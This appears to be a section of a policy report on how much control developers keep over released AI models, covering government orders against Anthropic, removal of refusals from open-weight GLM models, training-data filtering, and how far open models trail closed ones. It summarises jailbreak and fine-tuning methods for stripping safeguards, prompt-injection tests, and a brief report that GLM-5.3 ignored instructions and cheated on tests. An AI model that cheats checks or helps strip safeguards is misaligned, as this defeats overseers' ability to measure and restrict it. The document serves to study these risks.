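A developer has much less control when the customer itself holds the model on a network closed to outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that it cannot monitor its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and has no technical means of controlling them or shutting them down. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The government argued that Anthropic might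 manipulate its models to undermine military use. But at a hearing in a parallel case, S&P Global reports, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter deployed models. The government also conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update them without the Pentagon's consent, though an audit was under way.

Anthropic's usage policies forbid autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On a network that the company cannot see into, those rules are contract terms, backed only by the model's training. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic had good reason to fight over the wording because it had no technical control over how the model was used. Unlike a developer whose weights are downloaded anonymously, Anthropic does know who holds the weights and can decline to supply them with the next version.

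### The June 2026 suspension order

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government did not publish the order, so the details come mainly from Anthropic, though Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter ordering the suspension.

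The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer in the world by late that evening. The withdrawal also covered licensed hosts. AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

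A developer can ban a group of users only if it can identify them. Anthropic could, within hours, switch off a model used by hundreds of millions of people. But it shut out its American customers along with the people covered by the order because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that got the model to identify flaws in software. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests than before. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable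 5 returned the next day with the new classifier in place for all users. If the weights had been public, the order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing further copies, but existing copies would have kept running without the new classifier.

The episode also shows that a government can use a developer's control by giving the developer orders. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law, because it targeted the mere use of a model. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a government request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to the lack of a transparent legal process. Solaiman wrote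 in 2023 that keeping systems closed helps contain risks but also concentrates power.

### Downloaded and stolen copies

A company that downloads an open-weight model can run the agent on its own hardware with full administrator rights and no approval step. If the agent deletes the wrong database, the developer receives no log and has no account to close. The developer can publish a safer version, but the company need not install it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier for casual malicious users. Removal does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere.

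A developer loses all control over each downloaded copy of a model but may still control other uses of the same model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its V3 model and also sold access through its own API. It could monitor and ban API customers, but a banned customer with enough hardware could download the model and keep using it.

A licence can still forbid certain uses, as the licences of Meta's Llama models do. But the developer cannot see how people use the model, so it has to rely on complaints, news reports or luck to discover a breach. A large company with lawyers will probably obey the licence anyway, but someone who runs the model privately under a false name has little reason to.

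Developers have even less control once other people modify a released model. Toh and Jain describe a released model A from which other people make versions A₁ to Aₙ by training it further, merging it with other models or building it into agents. The developer's safety tests covered A, but nobody has to test the modified versions before using them, and people can build further versions from each one.

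Hardware limits who can run a downloaded model. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in 2025 that running even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, then among the strongest open-weight models, took at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total. The chips for DeepSeek V3 cost about $256,000. But people could rent machines by the hour, and smaller models trained from a DeepSeek system ran on a personal computer. Hardware costs restrict the resources an operator can give a system, but they don't let the developer decide what the system is permitted to do.

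If a model's weights are stolen or leaked, the developer has no licence to enforce and may not know that the copy exists. A developer that plans to publish a model can prepare it for release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data, but a stolen model may never have been prepared this way. It may also be more capable than any open model, because the best closed models are more capable than the best open ones. The thief still needs chips or a hosting provider to run it.

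### Tiers based on users and purposes

Some recent proposals focus on who can use a system rather than on what the developer hands over. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish availability (whether a developer has released something) from access (whether people can actually use it). Access in this sense depends on technical usability, how useful the system is for the task, and resources such as chips. By this measure, a closed model with a simple chat window may be more accessible to an unskilled criminal than an open-weight model that needs a rack of machines. This is a good reason not to read the table as a ranking of danger. A popular closed product can do more total harm than a little-used open-weight model, even though its developer has far more ways to stop the harm.

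Toh and Jain want regulators or other independent bodies, instead of developers, to decide who may use which systems. The first of their three tiers is for learning and consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download. The second is for research and business, with identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The third covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, with full logging and no public weights. A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these four criteria indicate different tiers, the highest applies.

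The autonomy criterion runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards the top tier. This makes sense for a finished agent, but the same downloaded model is level 0 in a chat window and level 3 once the company gives it control of the servers for a week. A regulator that placed the model in the first tier would have to either assume the most autonomy anyone might later give it or accept that the rating applies only to the version it examined.

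The second tier has a similar weakness. Toh and Jain allow "gated downloads" there, which require people to identify themselves before they get the weights, and they list monitoring and revocation among the controls that remain where access is gated. They also say, though, that a developer loses those controls over any downloaded copy. The developer still has a list of names, which may deter some people and help investigators later, but a listed user can remove the approval step or pass the file to someone who isn't on the list.

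*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers, and would make the openness of weights depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. But developers have to decide before anyone knows what a large number of operators will do with the model. A staged release helps because a developer can begin with a few partners and widen access as evidence comes in. The developer can also pull back, as Anthropic did in June, until the weights are public.

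## Experiments on changing a model after release

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can rely only on limits it built into them beforehand. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or try to keep the model from learning what it would need to fulfill them. A model that refuses to write a computer virus may still know how, so someone who removes the refusal could get the virus. If the model never learned enough about viruses to write one, someone would also have to teach it the subject.

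### Refusals in the released model

Refusals can fail before anyone modifies the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the Chinese developer Z.ai released it in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

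The evaluators also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks. Each task supplies a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can on the flaw. GLM-5.2 had up to 300 turns per task and never refused. It was apparently trained to refuse people who say they are planning a crime, and someone who wants a working attack can leave that out. Stricter training would also hinder defenders, who build the same attacks to test their own systems.

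GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It also refused none of SaferAI's tasks in dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The article doesn't say how many tasks there were, and zero refusals would be weaker evidence if there were only a few. Still, the hacking result fits what CAISI saw on ExploitBench. CAISI's biology findings were milder than SaferAI's, with GLM-5.2 answering sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison but much more often than the US ones.

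Part of this contrast arises because CAISI tested the US models with their developers' filters and GLM-5.2 without any, as someone who downloads it would use it. That is a fair comparison of what users encounter, but not of how well each developer trained its model to refuse. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out, anyone running the model can easily switch the filter off.

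GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking. CAISI tested it with public attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to make an agent work for the attacker instead of its operator, and none succeeded. Operators want this protection, so they have no reason to remove it. Limits that serve whoever holds the weights will probably last much better after release than limits that restrain that person. Even limits that serve the holder can weaken by accident, because fine-tuning for harmless purposes can bring out harmful behaviour.

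### Removing the refusals

CAISI did not test modified versions of GLM-5.2, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model. On open-weight models more generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that safeguards barely got in the way of the institute's recent tests, and that people with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training.

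Anthropic measured how easily users could get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques worked in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post by an advocate of running models on one's own machines, sets out the figures. GLM-5.3 refused when the researchers asked it outright to attack a critical system. They then tried three ways around the refusal, 50 times each. The success rate rose with the attacker's level of access.

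| What the attacker needs | GLM-5.3 complied | Same approach on Claude through its API |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 64% | Claude refused |
| Control over how the model runs | 92% | Not possible |
| The weights | 100% | Not possible |

Only the first row compares how the two developers trained their models. In the other two rows, Claude is protected because Anthropic keeps the weights, and a leaked copy would lose that protection. Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But developers of closed models can patch the models that everyone uses.

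Changing GLM-5.3's weights took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of computing on specialised chips and cost roughly $4,400. The model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards, and its score on science questions did not drop. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours and $1,200. The remaining refusals give little protection, because an operator can reword the request or ask again. Only one team has to pay for the change if it shares the result, and modified versions were online within days of the release.

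Z.ai said it held the weights back for two weeks after the launch to finish its safety evaluation and harden the model. A few thousand dollars' worth of computing was enough to remove whatever protections it added in that time.

GLM-5.3 had considerable skill at the kind of hacking it had refused to do. On ExploitBench, it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted to vetted partners. In a separate session, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. The test systems were isolated and nobody was defending them, so the results don't show how often a real attack would succeed. Anthropic sells closed models that compete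 with GLM-5.3, so its conclusions about open weights should be treated with care. Its figures on removing the refusals are less suspect, because anyone with the weights and a few thousand dollars can check them.

### Leaving knowledge out

In filtering, the developer removes text on a dangerous subject from the training data before training a model, so that the model never learns the subject properly. *Open Technical Problems* explains that this is done early because models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and largest stage of training, and developers have found it hard to remove knowledge later.

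The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. They then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The models remained substantially resistant even after this much training. Filtering outperformed earlier safeguards applied to finished models by more than a factor of ten, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

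The researchers got past the filter much more simply by putting the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would. The filtered models could then use it. The protection therefore holds when a model relies on what it learned in training, but weakens once an operator connects it to a good enough library of documents. Filtering should work best for knowledge that is hard to look up or takes experience to apply.

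Filtering has not always worked. *Open Technical Problems*, which shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, reports that OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it, so outsiders can't easily tell why some attempts succeed and others fail. The evidence suggests that the effects of filtering last when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a narrow scientific topic or a simple tendency such as toxic language. O'Brien's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it discarded many harmless documents.

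The biggest reason for doubt is size, since GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as O'Brien's models. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, or work out the missing material from harmless text on related subjects. Nobody knows how quickly either problem grows with size. A developer may also be unable to filter out hacking knowledge without losing the closely related knowledge needed to secure software.

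Researchers have also tried to protect a finished model by training it to resist later changes. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks during training so that the model learned to keep its safeguards. The safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the attack could defeat this kind of defence.

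Experiments of this kind can prove that a safeguard is removable, but not that it will withstand every attack. Researchers choose which attacks to try and when to stop, whereas a published model stays available to everyone who later thinks of another. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make removing them too burdensome for most people.

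A newer approach is modular training, which builds a model in separable parts. In a July 2026 policy statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was very difficult to apply guardrails to open-weight models. He mentioned research on modular training by Anthropic and the technology firm AE Studio as one of several methods that "may be promising" for such models. His remark is a reason to examine the method, but it doesn't show that the method withstands attacks.

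### Why autonomy is harder to limit

Restoring a filtered model's missing knowledge of biology takes expertise, because an attacker must find the right texts, gather enough of them, and check whether the model has learned them correctly. The people a developer most wants to stop often lack this expertise, which is why they would turn to a model. Removing a refusal requires no knowledge of biology, because the model already has that knowledge and the change to the weights only alters when the model will use it.

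Someone who holds a model's weights can train away its habit of asking for approval, just as they can train away a refusal. Often they don't need to, because they write the scaffold and can have it answer "yes" to every request for approval. Training a model to ask before it spends money doesn't change C, the set of things it could do if fully equipped. It only gets the model to act as though its operator permitted less. Filtering does shrink C, but it can't remove tools, accounts or money, because these were never in the weights.

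A developer could try to use filtering to limit autonomy by removing whatever teaches a model to plan, use tools and keep going after a setback. But customers pay for these skills. Z.ai, for example, announced GLM-5.2 under the title "Built for Long-Horizon Tasks". The skills are also too general to remove selectively, since a model that can find and fix a fault in a large program has learned most of what it needs to pursue other goals over many steps. Removing them all would create a durable limit, but few developers will choose to do so because it would weaken the model for nearly every purpose.

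Filtering therefore does more against deliberate misuse than against loss of control. It can deny a terrorist a knowledgeable assistant, but a model pursuing its own goals could look up much of what its developer had left out if a careless operator gave it internet access. Researchers would also have to decide which knowledge to remove, which is far less clear for loss of control than for biological weapons.

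### Capability added after release

A model can also improve after release with little further training, which makes the limits its developer measured outdated. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning from a stronger Google model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost around $14 at the $2 per chip-hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. The model's score on a 30-problem American mathematics competition rose from about 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also made it reason for longer before answering.

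A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, so the fine-tuning probably taught the model to make better use of what it had already learned. That would explain why it cost so little. If so, training a model to work carefully and persistently is about as easy as removing its refusals. This would make it harder to keep a knowledgeable model harmless by leaving it poor at long tasks, although a mathematics competition is very different from running a business or a cyberattack.

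GLM-5.3 is a larger example. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from further training. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in July and GLM-5.3 at 61.1% in September. The September score counted the best of three attempts at each task, which may account for part of the jump. GLM-5.3 also improved on Anthropic's test of taking full control of open-source programs, scoring 4% where GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Z.ai is a large developer with its own data and staff, and few holders of the June weights could have done the same. Still, its results show how much ability further training could add to a base model that was already finished in June.

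Outsiders can also improve a model's results without changing its weights. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) describes a scaffold that divides security work among specialised agents, which analyse code, build an attack or check the result. CyberGym tests whether an AI system can find software flaws and confirm that they are real. The scaffold solved 1,278 of 1,507 tasks (84.8%) with GLM-5.2, after reaching 84.0% with the older GLM-5.1. Z.ai reported 84.5% for the newer GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen.

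An older open-weight model in a purpose-built scaffold thus matched the reported scores of much newer models, including one that Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. Tencent and Z.ai may have run the test under different conditions. A proper comparison would test the same model in a plain scaffold and a specialised one. The match is also limited to finding flaws. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a flaw into a working attack, Z.ai reported scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

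More running time also helps. In a timed test by Z.ai, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six. The wording of a question can matter too. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. A capability score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, scaffold and budget, and whoever has the model next can change all three.

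Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can try to find out how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes how they fine-tuned the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

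*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models, came within 1.2 percentage points of o3 on one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI acknowledged that the release might add somewhat to the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

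This is much better evidence for a release decision than tests of the model as shipped, because it is closer to what a capable, malicious user would do. It is still an estimate from one team using the methods of 2025, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the weights if someone finds a better method. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI measured only how much a malicious person could get gpt-oss to do, not what the modified model would do on its own initiative for a careless operator.

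## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones

A developer can keep its strongest model closed and tightly restrict what it may do, but this limits what outsiders can do only until someone releases the weights of an equally strong model. That delay is the capability lag. Estimates since October 2025 range from about two to ten months, mainly because researchers have measured different abilities in different ways.

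### How researchers compute a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model's score on a test, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from difficult tests.

GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026, and scored 51. OpenAI had released the matching closed model, GPT-5.4, on March 5, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months. By the same method, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April 2026.

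GLM-5.2 was also nine points behind Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time. Open-weight models can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in points when closed models improve faster. The research group Epoch AI keeps a similar composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared. For models without this training, the pace was 6 points a year. A constant lag of six months therefore amounts to three points at the slower pace and seven at the faster one.

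The score gap between open-weight models and today's best model changes in jumps. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, close behind the leaders. The new release put every open-weight model further from the top in one day, but GLM-5.2's lag of 3.4 months stayed the same, because both dates used to calculate it are in the past. Some analysts count back from the present day instead of from the open model's release, so the lag they measure grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

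All these figures give the age of the closed models that open ones have now matched. A developer would usually rather know when an open model will match its newest closed one, but nobody can measure that until it happens.

The choice of tests also makes the gap hard to measure. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing all past models on one fixed set of tests, because each test suits the models of a particular era. Recent models all score near the maximum on an old test and appear equal, while older models all score near zero on a new one. yaroslavvb's index has the second problem, and he excluded one model from 2024 because the ranking at the bottom was unreliable.

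### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of three months, or about seven index points, since January 2023. The 2024 study included models from as far back as 2018, so the two estimates cover different periods, and the difference between them doesn't show that open-weight models caught up by nine months in one year.

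Epoch AI's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson repeated the exercise in May 2026, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. The gap averaged eight points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

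The four-month estimate depends on what counts as "significantly". Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test scores. If the open-weight model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, they treated it as having plausibly caught up. An open-weight model could therefore count as level with a closed one that was very probably better. When they required the open model's own score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. That fits the gap in points better, since eight points at 14 points a year is almost seven months. Six months is the better estimate of how long open-weight models took to catch up, although they might plausibly have done so in four.

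Epoch's figures from the autumn cover narrower skills. In September it tested how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies, reports that the top score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking skills.

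The date from which this lag is counted is not quite clear. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests counting back from October to March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so its lag at launch would then have been only four or five months. If Lee and Barry instead counted from the launch, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of January or February. This two-month difference in the starting point is as large as many of the changes that people read into these series.

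### Hacking tests by the UK and US governments

The UK AI Security Institute published its first public analysis of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It concludes that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

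The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen need only a general technical background, 25 need one to three years of experience in security, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

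The second test was a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Each model began with a foothold in the network and had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, without step-by-step instructions. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

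DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. V4-Pro must therefore trail the best closed models by at least seven months on this test, so the headline range of 4 to 7 months describes the better of the two open-weight models.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would cover about 71 V4-Pro runs. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. The institute rented the open-weight models from other companies, so the real costs may differ.

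UK AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because UK AISI has fewer tests of network attacks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms. The gap may have narrowed since 2025, but the evidence is weak because the old and new ranges overlap and the new one is based on two open-weight models.

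CAISI reached a closely matching result on hacking in its July assessment of GLM-5.2, finding the model's skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. In general ability, it found GLM-5.2 most similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of six months.

CAISI gets these overall comparisons from a statistical model first developed for school examinations. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results, so it can compare models that took partly different tests. On its scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

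Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. Moonshot launched it on July 16 and later published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms. Before Moonshot published them, the British and American institutes tested the model together for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table gives the results, with the ExploitBench averages taken from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Full control means that the model's attack could run any code on the target.

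| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The evaluators call these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the filters around the US models, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer gets.

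Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on April 23, completed it in two of ten and was the second model to do so, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By this measure Kimi K3 was about three months behind GPT-5.5, a much smaller gap than its average of 17 steps suggests. The strongest closed models completed the attack in six or seven runs of ten. An attacker who can tolerate nine failures may care most about getting one success, but someone who runs an agent once will usually get a result near the average.

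These results were soon out of date. In September, GLM-5.3's best-of-three score on ExploitBench was almost twice Kimi K3's. Irregular, a security research firm, then ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, which was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model but still behind the leading closed ones. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it cheated to get some of its answers, which a test that only checks for correct answers would count as skill.

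### Why the figures differ

Even for a single model, GLM-5.2, estimates of the lag behind closed models vary by a factor of two, although everyone can count from the same release date.

| Test | Closed model it matched | Release of that model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Narrow hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 4.3 months |
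| Combined hacking tests (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 4.3 months |
| Combined general tests (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 6.1 months |
| Simulated network attack (UK AISI) | Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 6.7 months |

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 tests, eight of which keep their questions private. It found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. One reason for the difference may be that developers can train for public tests, deliberately or because the questions end up in the training data.

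The analysts divided each test's scale into thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart. For each threshold, they measured the lag between the first closed model to cross it and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed some of them on January 20, 2025, so the lag for each of those was 4.3 months. The method gave about 110 data points. The analysts dropped a threshold if a model missing from the results would probably have crossed it first and changed the lag substantially. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to make most of these judgements and overruled it in some cases.

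Other factors may have increased the lag measured on private tests. Testers often run open-weight models through outside companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a faulty setup at such a company can lower the scores. OpenAI funded one of the private mathematics tests and has access to most of its problems. The first model to cross a threshold probably had some luck, which favours closed models if a test includes more of them.

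Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the setup. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, about six points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 41.7%, about 36 points below GPT-5.5's 78.0%. Secrecy may not explain all of the wider gap on PortBench, since the tests differ in other ways and scores bunch together near the top of an easier test. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

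A single public test can show no lag. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that it did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests.

A composite index can also be a poor guide to a model's hacking skills. Kimi K3 matched or slightly trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the usual public tests, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who also noticed some brittleness. On ExploitBench, however, it scored less than half as high as the leading closed models. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs, which would contain little about hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. GLM-5.2, by contrast, had a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability in CAISI's tests.

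Light preparation has the opposite effect. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. People who download a model can build a scaffold for one purpose, as Tencent did for GLM-5.2, and keep improving it for months. Closed models also gain from better scaffolds, so better scaffolds probably increase what an open-weight model can do more than they reduce how far it trails.

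The comparisons also leave out models that nobody outside the developer can test. Edwards and Emberson include only models with enough public scores, and say that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models. The lag behind the best existing model is therefore longer than the published figures. A developer estimating how long its newest model will remain unmatched would have to add the time it withholds the model to the published lag.

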